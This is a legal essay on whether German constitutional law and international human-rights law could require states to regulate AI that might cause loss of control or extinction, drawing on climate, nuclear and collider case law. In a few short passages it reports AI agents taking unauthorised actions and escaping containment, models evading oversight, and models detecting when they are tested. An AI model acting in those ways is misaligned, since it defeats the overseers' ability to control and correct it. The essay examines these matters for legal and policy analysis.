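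However, the example depends on its deadline, which is an assumption. If the danger would not arise until 2041, the country could wait until 2031, spread the work over ten years and need no rationing. If the danger arose in 2028, even the early start would be too late. In the climate case, the time pressure came from the carbon budget and the constitutional duty under Article 20a to stay within it. AI has no agreed equivalent of the carbon budget that would fix the date, and no equivalent of Article 20a that would oblige parliament to meet it.

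A country that waited until 2031 might even have fewer facilities closed at any time than under the early plan, only about 38, if engineers had learned to do the work in two weeks. The German judges acknowledged that a path fixed too early could waste the potential for development (para. 253), which is why they let the legislature plan in stages. For the climate, the balance still favoured starting early, because every year of delay used up part of the carbon budget. For AI, delay is harmful only if reliance on the systems grows faster than the ability to control them, and a claimant would have to show that it does.

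A supporter of early action could answer that making a plan costs much less than carrying it out. Parliament might require manual controls in every new hospital from 2027 and review older hospitals every two years. Geiger describes the 2021 standard as largely procedural, since the judges decided whether the state must act and left parliament to decide how much. Judges could demand a plan for AI without knowing when the danger would arise, provided that the constitution gave the plan a goal.

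### Has the reasoning spread beyond the climate?

Other areas of law offer a test of whether the advance effect can work without Article 20a. Kirchhof's *Intertemporale Freiheitssicherung* (2022) extended the idea to social security and public debt. Calliess replied that it does not transfer readily, because the carbon budget is an essential part of it. He feared that extending it would make the court a "guardian of intergenerational justice" that decides political conflicts belonging in parliament. He is not neutral about the climate order, since he sat until 2020 on the expert council whose figures the judges used, but here he argued for limits on a decision whose outcome he welcomed. In January 2026 the court rejected a student's complaint about pensions, which suggests that its judges also want limits.

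The strongest evidence in the other direction comes from a ruling on public debt. Since 2009 a rule in the Basic Law known as the debt brake has limited new federal borrowing to 0.35% of gross domestic product a year, with exceptions for emergencies. In 2021 parliament authorised an extra €60 billion of borrowing because of the pandemic. When the government did not need the money, parliament moved the authorisation to a fund for energy and climate projects. The Federal Constitutional Court declared this void on 15 November 2023. It said that a limit on borrowing narrows what a democracy can do now but "also serves to secure it for the future".

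Waldhoff (2024), in *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom*, sees the same basic idea in the debt ruling as in the climate order, that limits on freedom now can preserve freedom later. But he adds that "freedom" in the debt ruling means the state's ability to enact policies, not the fundamental rights of individuals.

This second meaning fits a loss of control fairly well. A country that could no longer correct the systems it depended on would have lost its ability to enact policies, even if no official had restricted anybody's rights. But the debt ruling rested on an express constitutional rule with a numerical limit, and there is no such rule for AI. Opposition members of parliament brought the case under a procedure for reviewing statutes, which did not require them to show a violation of their own rights, so the ruling does not suggest that a citizen could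 have won it. The ruling also took €60 billion from a climate fund in the name of the future. An opponent of strict AI rules could similarly argue that slower development would leave later generations with less wealth and fewer choices.

The most useful precedents for individuals may be older than the climate order. When the Federal Constitutional Court introduced the intertemporal guarantee of freedom, it cited several of its own decisions on the right to vote (para. 122). One of them, from 2011, concerned Germany's guarantees for Greece and the euro rescue fund. The court held that voters can complain if parliament gives up so much control over the budget that later parliaments can no longer decide for themselves. The complaints failed because the Bundestag had kept enough control.

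A law that handed tax collection or the power supply to AI systems, on terms that no later parliament could reverse, would raise a similar problem. A voter could challenge it without relying on a carbon budget or Article 20a, because her complaint would be that parliament had given away the power she elects it to exercise. No court has extended the right to vote in this way. The argument is also weaker if control is lost through thousands of separate decisions by private companies. Parliament would then have failed to prevent the loss rather than given its power away, and the voter would have to rely on the duty to protect.

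## How much proof of a catastrophic risk have courts required?

A person who wants a court to make the state protect her from AI has to show that AI is dangerous, whichever right she relies on. Nobody can prove in advance that a technology will kill everyone or permanently escape human control, so courts must decide how much evidence short of proof is enough. German judges have faced this question since the 1970s, first over a nuclear reactor and later over a particle collider that one woman feared would destroy the Earth. They accept a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, but they have never accepted the size of the harm as a substitute for evidence.

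### The residual risk of a nuclear reactor

In December 1972 the authorities issued a first construction permit for a nuclear power station at Kalkar, in western Germany. It was a fast breeder reactor, designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. An administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for a technology with such consequences, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht).

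In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a rule in the Atomic Energy Act that allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The court accepted that the state may license a reactor even if nobody can rule out an accident with certainty. But the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the consequences would be, the lower it had to be. The court held that citizens of a technological society have to live with the residual risk, meaning the risk that practical reason cannot exclude.

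The farmer's side objected that the Act was vague, but the judges thought the vagueness was useful. A fixed safety limit would have reflected only what was known when parliament wrote it, whereas a reference to "existing scientific knowledge" obliges the authorities to demand more as researchers learn more. The judges refused to predict whether breeder technology would be useful or harmful, because they had no legal criteria for doing so. Kalkar was a prototype, and parliament would decide about industrial use in the 1990s at the earliest. If signs of danger appeared before then, parliament would have to act. It never made the decision on industrial use, because the government abandoned the finished reactor in 1991 without operating it.

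Kalkar would help a claimant in an AI case because it ties the acceptable probability of a harm to its severity. But the operator at Kalkar needed a licence, so it had to show that the plant was safe enough. Where a company needs no licence to train a model, the burden of proof falls on the person who objects.

### A collider that might destroy the Earth

A German woman living in Zurich believed that collisions in the Large Hadron Collider, under the border between Switzerland and France, could create miniature black holes that would grow by drawing in the matter around them. In the worst case, she said, the planet had less than five years left. The collider belongs to CERN, the European Organisation for Nuclear Research, of which Germany is a member. She asked the courts to make the German government use its powers as a member state to cap the collider's energy at a level that older machines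 had already reached. The lower courts refused. She then argued before the Federal Constitutional Court that the government had to intervene for as long as nobody had refuted the warning by experiment.

Most physicists saw no danger, for several independent reasons. The collider might not create any black holes. If it did, they should evaporate at once. Even if they were stable, cosmic rays have struck the atmosphere in the same way throughout Earth's history without harm. If such black holes could destroy celestial bodies, white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense, could not exist.

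A three-judge chamber turned the complaint away on 18 February 2010, but its order, Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), case 2 BvR 2502/08, is the most detailed German statement on how the size of a harm affects the proof required. Under the order, nobody can demand the exclusion of every imaginable risk, but a purely theoretical danger can in exceptional cases count as an interference with the right to life. The greater the potential harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act (para. 12). For grave harm to large numbers of people, it is enough in principle that someone has recognised early signs of the danger becoming real.

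The judges set a stricter standard for harm on an "apocalyptic" scale. If a scientific project could cause such harm, the harm must be practically ruled out according to the state of science and technology. Public authorities must take precautions when scientists are discussing an intelligible possibility of catastrophe, or when experts at least cannot completely rule it out. If the state itself takes part in the risky activity, it must stop (para. 13).

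The complainant lost even though these sentences, read alone, seem to favor her, since the harm she alleged was the destruction of the Earth. She failed a separate requirement that the judges applied first. A complainant must give a coherent account of the danger, and "even the (supposed) size" of the harm does not release her from this duty (para. 26). The size of the harm only lowers the probability she must show once she has given such an account. The judges reasoned that without this requirement, authorities could not tell relevant warnings from hypothetical prophecies, and anyone could stop any research project by inventing a sufficiently terrible outcome.

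Under the order, a coherent warning must engage with other experts' attempts to refute it, argue at a competent technical level, and not contradict the field's accepted background knowledge. Others must be able to check the causal story independently, and isolated warnings are not enough. The complainant had supplemented her theory with ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or even worked out in outline. The minority of scientists on her side claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while the majority considered them refuted. In AFP's English version of the order, reported in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), she had been "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

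The judges also explained why Kalkar did not help her. In that case, everyone agreed that radioactivity kills but disagreed about whether engineers could contain it, whereas in the CERN case the parties disagreed about whether the danger existed at all.

The order still requires the state to gather information as broadly as possible and have experts assess the risk when it enters unexplored scientific territory. Once the government has done this responsibly, judges will not replace its assessment with their own. The duty must not become so heavy that it stifles research, which the Basic Law also protects.

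Other opponents of the collider also failed in court. Walter Wagner, an American who described himself as a nuclear physicist, sued CERN and the US Department of Energy in Hawaii. He had also sued over a smaller American collider in 1999. American courts dismissed his case without ruling on the physics. The German article *Der Weltuntergang juristisch* ("The end of the world in law") also mentions complaints to the European Court of Human Rights. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that a later German ruling found a hazard impossible in view of CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008.

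In the 2008 report, CERN's own physicists examined black holes, vacuum bubbles, magnetic monopoles and strangelets (hypothetical lumps of exotic matter) and found no risk (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). CERN was assessing its own project, but the report rested on published physics, so any competent physicist could look for mistakes. An AI developer's report on its own unreleased model is harder to check, because outsiders usually have neither the model nor the full test results.

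### What made the climate evidence good enough

Climate litigants had little difficulty meeting the coherence requirement, but *Neubauer* still adds to the German standard in two ways. First, the 2021 decision quotes paragraph 13 of the collider order on the state's obligation to avert "apocalyptic" threats. The quotation appears in a side discussion, but language from a small chamber's refusal to hear a complaint now has the support of a full senate.

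The other addition is a rule on uncertainty in the fourth headnote (a summary of the main holdings) of the English text of the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Climate Change* order (2021). Where science is uncertain about causes that matter for the environment, the legislature must take account of "sufficiently reliable indications" that serious or irreversible harm is possible. The duty can therefore arise without a finding that harm is probable. The court supported the rule with the UN climate convention, which contains a version of the precautionary principle, but derived it from Article 20a, the environmental clause, so it does not automatically apply to AI. A claimant in an AI case would do better to cite Kalkar and the collider order, which rest on the right to life and general constitutional duties.

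The climate indications were reliable mainly because of how the IPCC produces its reports, which the judges described in some detail (paras 16 and 17). The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors summarise the worldwide literature and must agree on an assessment, state how confident they are, and disclose contradictory views and gaps. Independent experts review the text, and the member governments then adopt the summary for policymakers, which may contain only what is in the main report.

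Because of this process, the parties in *Neubauer* could argue about what followed from the IPCC's figures without disputing the figures. The complainants thought the estimates too generous and the government thought them too uncertain to use, but both accepted them as a fair reflection of current knowledge. The position was similar in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, where the European Court of Human Rights referred to sufficiently reliable indications that climate change exists and threatens human rights (para. 436).

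The German court also left the legislature leeway over the carbon budget and the temperature limit because of uncertainty. The IPCC had compared temperature limits without prescribing one. However, the judges held that new and reliable findings could oblige the legislature to choose again (para. 212).

### One per cent in thirty years

A private lawsuit against the German energy company RWE shows how a claim can fail on probability alone. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, owns a house in the Andean city of Huaraz, about 25 km from the glacial lake Palcacocha. He argued that warming was melting the glaciers and swelling the lake, which made a flood wave more likely to hit his house. In 2015 he sued RWE for its share of the cost of protection. His lawyers first put RWE's share of global emissions at 0.47%, but the figure had fallen to 0.38% by the time of the decision, according to Columbia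 Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*. Terra Daily reported that about €17,000 was at stake.

A court in Essen dismissed Saul Luciano Lliuya's suit against RWE in 2016. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm allowed his appeal to proceed in 2017 and took evidence for years. EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025) mentions a visit to Peru in May 2022 and a two-day hearing of experts in March 2025. The court dismissed the appeal on 28 May 2025.

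Lliuya relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets owners demand that someone stop interfering with their property. If the interference has not yet happened, it must be imminent. The court's two experts put the chance of a flood wave reaching the house within 30 years at about 1%. Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) adds that the water would have stood at most 20 cm deep and would not have damaged the structure. Lliuya's own expert argued that thawing permafrost was weakening the rock and that a "climate factor" raised the probability to 10% or even 20%, but the judges followed the experts they had appointed.

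Paul Grimm and Jan-Erik Schirmer's *Success Without Victory* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) criticises how those experts reached 1%. The experts considered glacier collapses and ice avalanches as triggers for a flood but left out rockfalls. They also assumed that such events would continue at their past frequency, although the IPCC expects them to become more frequent in high mountains. They rejected the climate factor because there were no local data on permafrost, and Grimm and Schirmer reply that someone should then have collected the data. Their criticism seems fair, although even at two or three times the estimated probability, the flood would still have been unlikely and shallow.

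The court did not need to go further, but it spent some 60 of its 139 pages on whether a large emitter can be liable in principle, and concluded that it can. RWE had argued that its 0.38% share was too small to matter. The judges answered that every emission adds to the risk, so the danger would be slightly smaller without RWE, and that RWE's share was large compared with that of other emitters. They used the same comparison to answer the fear that everyone could sue everyone, since ordinary drivers and farmers emit too little to be liable. They also found that fossil fuel companies could have foreseen the danger by the mid-1960s at the latest. Finally, they held that RWE could not defend itself by saying that its plants had complied with public law, because private law can impose stricter duties.

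According to Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025), the Hamm court never assessed the science that attributes particular events to climate change, because Lliuya had not shown that his house was in danger. Grimm and Schirmer think that a neighbour closer to the river might have won. A future claimant would still face the questions the Hamm court left undecided, and other German courts are free to disagree with it on liability. RWE presented the outcome as a failure for the organisations behind the suit, and warned in *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) that this kind of liability would have unforeseeable consequences for German industry.

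An AI claimant could use the reasoning on causation and foreseeability, but she would first have to overcome the point on which Lliuya lost. Suits between private parties have no express sliding scale for apocalyptic harm like the one in the collider order, and the word "imminent" is hard to apply to a catastrophe with no date.

### The evidence on AI in 2026

The nearest thing AI has to an IPCC report is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio and colleagues judged in February that existing systems were still well short of what loss of control would require. The report gives no agreed probability of extinction. It does find that models have become better at detecting when they are being tested, which matters to anyone who relies on safety tests. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but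 if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It is still the largest survey on the subject. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, within 100 years. The question combined the two harms, so the answer doesn't show how much of the 5% is extinction. Two other groups answered questions without a time limit. The median answer was 10% for catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI, but 5% for AI catastrophes of every kind. The first category is part of the second and cannot be more probable, so the wording must have influenced the answers.

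In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists on catastrophic risks debate for months with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. The debate hardly narrowed the gap. Neither group has a record on questions of this kind, and both underestimated near-term progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a model about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9%. A model reached that standard in July 2025.

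Some of the strongest warnings about AI have come from its developers. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, a report on a lawsuit by non-profit groups, says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes, and that an Anthropic employee put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at 10%. It also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying in 2015 that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". He added that there would be great companies in the meantime, so a judge might not take the remark as a forecast.

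These statements would mainly help a claimant show that the risk was foreseeable. The Hamm judges had to reconstruct what energy companies could have known in the 1960s, whereas AI executives have put their fears on record. The statements are weaker evidence of the risk's size, because nobody has published a calculation behind the 25%, and "disastrous" covers much more than extinction. A company may also have commercial reasons to describe its product as very powerful.

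In the year's incidents, AI agents took unauthorised actions and in some cases escaped the environments meant to contain them. This shows that some steps towards a loss of control can happen in practice. People regained control each time, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether a loss could become permanent.

Judged by the collider order, the warnings about AI are much stronger than the warning about black holes. Many scientists share them, critics and supporters have argued over them in print for years, and outsiders can repeat some of the experiments. The AI project's own leaders accept that there is a danger, whereas CERN's physicists denied that the collider posed one. The AI dispute is therefore somewhat more like Kalkar, where the parties all acknowledged a danger and argued about whether people could manage it.

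A claimant can point to tests in which a model evaded oversight, but no test shows how an escaped system would go on to kill everyone or keep control permanently. If she fills that gap with a scenario nobody can check, she risks the objection that defeated the complainant in 2010. A German court would probably find the account of AI's danger coherent enough to require the government to investigate. It is much less certain that the court would treat extinction as something experts cannot rule out, with the strict consequences the order attaches to that.

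### The same number in two kinds of case

The published estimates of extinction risk cover different periods, so they need to be converted to the same period before they can be compared with the flood risk. If the annual risk is constant and the probability over *T* years is *p*, the probability over 30 years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(30/*T*). The survey's 5% within 100 years becomes 1 − 0.95^0.3, or about 1.5%, within 30 years.

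| Event and source of the estimate | As published | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Flood at Lliuya's house, court's experts | about 1% in 30 years | about 1% |
| The same flood, Lliuya's expert | 10% to 20% | 10% to 20% |
| Extinction through AI, superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.15% |
| Extinction through AI, AI specialists in the same exercise | 3% by 2100 | 1.2% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment through AI, surveyed researchers | 5% within 100 years | 1.5% |

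The Hamm judges found the chance of a shallow flood too small to act on, and on these figures the median AI researcher gives human extinction, or something comparable, only a slightly higher chance. If only probability counted, an AI claimant would be in roughly Lliuya's position.

Under the collider order, the result could be the opposite. At Huaraz, the harm was 20 cm of water in one house, and a 1% chance of it was too low for the claim to succeed. Here the harm is the death of everyone, and the state must ensure that science can practically exclude it. No one would describe a 1% chance as practically excluded, and even the superforecasters' figure, about one in 700 over 30 years, would be hard to describe that way. So a probability that would defeat a claim under the Civil Code might be enough under the duty to protect life.

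For the sake of comparison, this conversion assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the century, though none of the respondents said so. The assumption is doubtful because most people who worry about AI expect the danger to be greatest in the first decades after systems become much more capable than humans. If they are right, nearly all of the 5% might fall within the next 30 years.

A more serious problem is that the numbers in the table are of different kinds. The court's experts started from records of how often ice had broken off near the lake, then added a physical model of a wave's path down the valley and its depth at a particular address. Everyone could see what was in dispute. Including rockfalls or the climate factor would have raised the figure, and Grimm and Schirmer could say which data would have shown by how much.

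There are no past AI extinctions to study and no accepted model of how one would happen. A respondent who answers 5% has weighed arguments and turned an impression into a number, and another who gives the same answer may have a different catastrophe in mind. When the median moves from 5% to 10% because of the wording, or differs by a factor of eight between two groups of forecasters, nobody can name a measurement that would show which figure is right.

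The flood figure also depended on judgment, since somebody decided to leave out rockfalls, and the IPCC uses judgment when it states its confidence in a finding. Surveys of expert opinion are some evidence too, because they show that concern is widespread among people who know the field, which is one of the questions in the collider order. But they cannot show how large the danger is, as Lliuya needed his expert to do. The Hamm judges refused even to adjust a measured frequency without local data, so they would be unlikely to accept an estimate based on judgment alone.

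### What an AI counterpart to the IPCC would supply

An AI panel would have to produce a better extinction probability for a claim like Lliuya's. It could do without one for a claim based on the duty to protect life, because under the collider order the question is whether experts can rule the catastrophe out. A panel could answer that without choosing between 0.38% and 5%. It would have to say which scenarios are coherent, which ones the available evidence excludes, and which ones remain open, and include the reasons of members who disagree. Physicists could give such an answer about black holes because cosmic rays had already produced comparable collisions without causing a catastrophe.

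The panel would also have to break the danger into steps and state its confidence in each. It could start with Bengio and colleagues' conditions for active loss of control. Researchers can measure a good deal about what systems can do and how they tend to behave. Governments can track how much access people give them, for instance by recording which power stations and payment systems depend on AI that staff cannot switch off. With the steps separated, a judge could see that the least certain one is from a system that has escaped to a system that nobody can ever stop, and how much of the conclusion depends on it.

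Judges would need a comparison as well. The IPCC's report on 1.5°C was useful in court because it compared two futures and described what would be worse in the warmer one. An AI panel could similarly compare what would happen if developers had to pass independent containment tests before training larger models with what would happen if they didn't. This would also help with causation, since the European Court asks whether a measure had a real prospect of reducing the harm. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The German judges gave the IPCC authority because it left that decision to others, so a panel that tried to make the decision itself would lose some of that authority.

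Finally, the panel would need access to the evidence and a procedure that both sides accept. The IPCC works from published literature, but much of what matters about the most capable AI models is known only to the companies that build them. A panel that relied on what developers chose to disclose could be criticised for depending on an interested party. The same could be said of CERN's safety report, but anyone can check the physics in it. Government approval of the panel's summary would also help, because a state that has approved a summary line by line finds it hard to dispute it in court, as Switzerland and Germany found in their climate cases.

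In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI to assess existing research every year. If the panel's reports state confidence levels and record dissent, as the IPCC's do, a claimant could cite them as reliable indications in the sense of *Neubauer*. If they report only that experts disagree, a government could cite them in its defence. Under the collider order, a government that has examined the risk responsibly may rely on the prevailing scientific view, and a divided panel would leave it free to choose which view to follow.

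## Does the right to life already oblige states to regulate AI that might cause extinction?

The German collider order requires public authorities to take precautions against a catastrophe that experts cannot rule out, but it binds only Germany. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already imposes a similar duty on every state for AI. The three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong found no earlier legal work that had settled the question.

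### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises:

1. AI may cause human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but nobody can show that the chance is zero.
2. The precautionary principle forbids states to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. It is a general principle of international law that also applies outside environmental protection.
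3. The right to life obliges states to protect people against threats to their lives, including threats that private companies create.
4. Where a threat is large, grave and uncertain, precaution is part of that duty to protect.

Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must assess and regulate AI development now, without waiting for proof that a catastrophe is likely or near.

They treat a government's own AI projects separately. States may not take life arbitrarily, and any interference with life must be proportionate to a legitimate aim. No aim could justify extinction, so a government would have to reconsider a military system if engineers could not build it to respect the right to life. International human rights law does not bind private companies in this way, so the argument for regulating them depends on the state's duty to protect.

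The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect life to natural hazards such as mudslides, so a government could not escape the duty by arguing that an AI system had acted on its own. Druzin and colleagues also argue that a state must protect people abroad from dangers that arise on its territory, and they can cite the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in support. The European Court refused to extend the duty that far in *Duarte Agostinho*. This refusal matters less for extinction than for climate change, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the people of the developer's own country.

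Druzin and colleagues cite neither *Neubauer* nor *KlimaSeniorinnen*, although they cite a climate opinion that another international tribunal delivered six weeks after the Swiss ruling. They draw on climate law through treaties and the precautionary principle, so they need neither a carbon budget nor the advance effect. But they do not address the fact that the judges in the Swiss case avoided the right to life and decided under Article 8, which is awkward for an argument based on the right to life.

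The argument covers extinction but not every loss of control. Druzin and colleagues describe a future in which nobody can control a powerful AI system but it continues to serve human welfare. They consider this undesirable, because people would lose much of their agency, but not catastrophic.

### Does precaution bind states outside environmental law?

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which states adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", it rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Anyone applying the principle to AI has to show that it now extends beyond environmental protection.

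There is some evidence that it has. States have written precaution into treaties on chemicals and biotechnology. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety lets members adopt provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient. EU courts treat precaution as a general principle of EU law that also covers health and consumer safety. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that legislators must act once they know of serious scientific information about potential risks from a relatively new product.

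The evidence on the other side is at least as strong, and Druzin and colleagues report much of it in their footnotes. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body said that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel said that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend" towards customary status, even in an environmental case. Precaution therefore looks like an established principle in environmental law and in the EU, and an emerging one elsewhere.

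States also disagree about what the principle demands. On the weakest reading, it only permits regulation. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. That ruling would help a government defend AI restrictions against a trading partner, but it would not oblige an unwilling government to regulate.

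A stronger reading makes precaution part of due diligence, the obligation to make a serious effort to prevent harm but not to guarantee success. Under the 2011 opinion, states that sponsor companies mining the deep seabed must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even if the evidence is insufficient, and they breach their obligation if they disregard those indications. A government that licenses AI developers would be in a similar position, though no treaty yet makes it the developers' sponsor.

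The strongest reading reverses the burden of proof, so that the developer must show that its system is safe. Similarly, a 1992 convention on the North-East Atlantic required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste to report studies showing that the dumping would be harmless. Judge Weeramantry of the ICJ defended such a reversal in a 1995 dissent, arguing that the party that creates a danger often holds most of the information about it. That reasoning fits unreleased AI models well. But in 2010 the ICJ declined to reverse the burden in a dispute over pulp mills, and Druzin and colleagues concede that this reading lacks sufficient international support.

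Claimants may not need a general principle of precaution. If the bodies that interpret the right to life already accept that states have duties when risks are uncertain, a claimant can rely on that right without settling the principle's status.

### How near and how certain must the danger be?

In General Comment 36 (2019), the Human Rights Committee interpreted the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as requiring states to exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. It said a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. The Committee also endorsed a precautionary approach, but in a passage on environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin and colleagues extend this passage to AI, arguing that rights must be effective in practice. They quote Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, who compared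 waiting until the last minute to "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted".

General comments are not binding, although courts often take them seriously. The Covenant also does not bind every state that matters for AI. The United States is a party, but China has signed without ratifying. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty. This is persuasive for the ban on arbitrary killing, but it is less clear that custom also includes a duty to regulate a technology whose danger scientists dispute.

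The Committee's decisions on individual complaints have been more cautious than its general comment. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), people from the Torres Strait Islands complained about rising seas. The Committee found that Australia had violated their rights to private life and to their culture, but not their right to life, since Australia still had time to protect them. Druzin and colleagues cite the case to show that a threat need not be imminent, because the Committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away. But a claimant who feared an AI catastrophe in 2040 could expect the same answer on the right to life. Her best reply would be that the islanders could still move to safety after the sea began to rise, whereas nobody could escape extinction.

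European case law starts from a harder test. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person, and it rejected the family's right-to-life claim. Few warnings about AI would pass that test, because they don't specify a date or a particular victim. Druzin and colleagues reply that the test belongs to policing, where officers must decide whether to guard one person against another.

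The Court's judgments on dangerous activities support them. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) arose from a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people living beside it. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. The Court held that a state must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of a dangerous activity, and must make those responsible take practical steps to protect people. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008) it applied a similar duty to mudslides that struck a town in the Caucasus. In these cases, the duty follows from the nature of the hazard and applies even if the state does not know who will die.

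But both judgments came after people had died, and both hazards were familiar. Engineers knew that rubbish produces methane, and mudslides had hit the Russian town before. People who complain before a disaster have had less success. In 1997 neighbours of a Swiss nuclear power station lost a case about access to a court because they could not show that renewing its licence exposed them to a specific, grave and imminent danger. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the European Court of Human Rights repeated that anyone who complains of a future violation must produce "reasonable and convincing evidence of the likelihood" that it will affect them personally, and that suspicion or conjecture is not enough (para. 470).

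The most helpful judgment for an AI claimant is probably the European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, decided in January 2025. For decades, criminal groups had dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste around Naples and Caserta, in an area Italians call the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"). In 1997 a witness from organised crime told parliament about the burials, but his statements remained secret until October 2013. The government adopted an emergency decree and listed 57 municipalities for investigation only in December of that year. Some applicants had cancer, and others had lost relatives to it.

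Italy asked the judges to consider the case only under Article 8, as they had the Swiss complaint. They applied Article 2 and found a violation, which Blackstone Chambers, a group of London barristers, describes as one of the first such findings on large-scale pollution. Italy could not rely on the lack of scientific certainty about how the waste had affected a particular applicant's health, because it had a duty to investigate the danger and had failed to do so. The legal scholar Corina Heri (2025) calls this a risk-based approach to causality, since the applicants did not have to prove that the waste had made them ill.

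*Cannavacciuolo* still requires a real danger. A commentary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *In the Land of Fires, Italy has violated the right to life*, describes the state's duty to protect life in terms of a "real and imminent risk", particularly from inherently dangerous activities such as waste treatment. Nobody doubted that toxic waste can kill; the uncertainty was about which people it had harmed and how badly. With AI, experts disagree about whether a system could cause extinction at all. The judgment therefore supports a duty to investigate much more strongly than a duty to stop development.

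The duty to investigate would still require a government that hosts a leading developer to examine that developer's models, or have someone independent do so, and then act on the findings. In September 2023 the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, repeated the AI executives' warning about extinction to the UN General Assembly, so Britain would struggle to call the danger unforeseeable.

### What would the duty contain?

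Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work. *Öneryıldız* already suggests licensing and supervision, and the five points on which the Strasbourg judges examined Swiss climate policy suggest how to organise them. No court has drawn up such a list for AI, but one could look like this:

| Point examined for Switzerland | Possible counterpart for advanced AI |
|---|---|
| A carbon budget or other quantified limit | Thresholds of capability or computing power above which a developer needs a licence |
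| Intermediate targets | Dates by which developers must pass tests of shutdown and containment |
| Proof that the state is meeting its targets | Published findings by evaluators who are independent of the developers and can examine the models |
| Targets that keep up with the evidence | A review of the thresholds every year and after any serious incident |
| Action in good time | Rules that apply before a training run begins |

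Judges could see from the statute that a country had no threshold, licence or independent testing for AI models, just as they could see that Switzerland had no carbon budget, without deciding how dangerous the models are. If a claimant argued instead that an existing threshold was ten times too high, the judges would probably defer to the government.

Existing law contains parts of this list. The EU's AI Act sets a computing-power threshold, but developers don't need a licence to cross it. Its rules for high-risk systems provide for a stop button or similar procedure, though Druzin and colleagues doubt that a button would work against a system that could anticipate its use. A Californian bill would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down fully before they began training it, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Druzin and colleagues also say that the AI Act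 does not directly address extinction. That criticism is somewhat weaker now that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice commit to assessing the risk of losing control, but signing is voluntary.

An AI equivalent of the Paris temperature goal is harder to find. Governments had agreed on that goal, scientists could measure progress towards it, and experts could turn it into a national emissions budget.

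States could instead agree on a ceiling on the probability of extinction, for instance one in a million per year. But regulators could not tell whether a company had stayed below it, because the published estimates are impressions rather than measurements.

Red lines for what AI systems may do are more promising. In March 2024 a group of leading scientists, meeting in Beijing, proposed that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Evaluators can test for much of this. The same red line can apply to every developer in every country, so it does not have to be divided into national shares as a temperature goal does. That would avoid the dispute over fairness that troubled the German judges.

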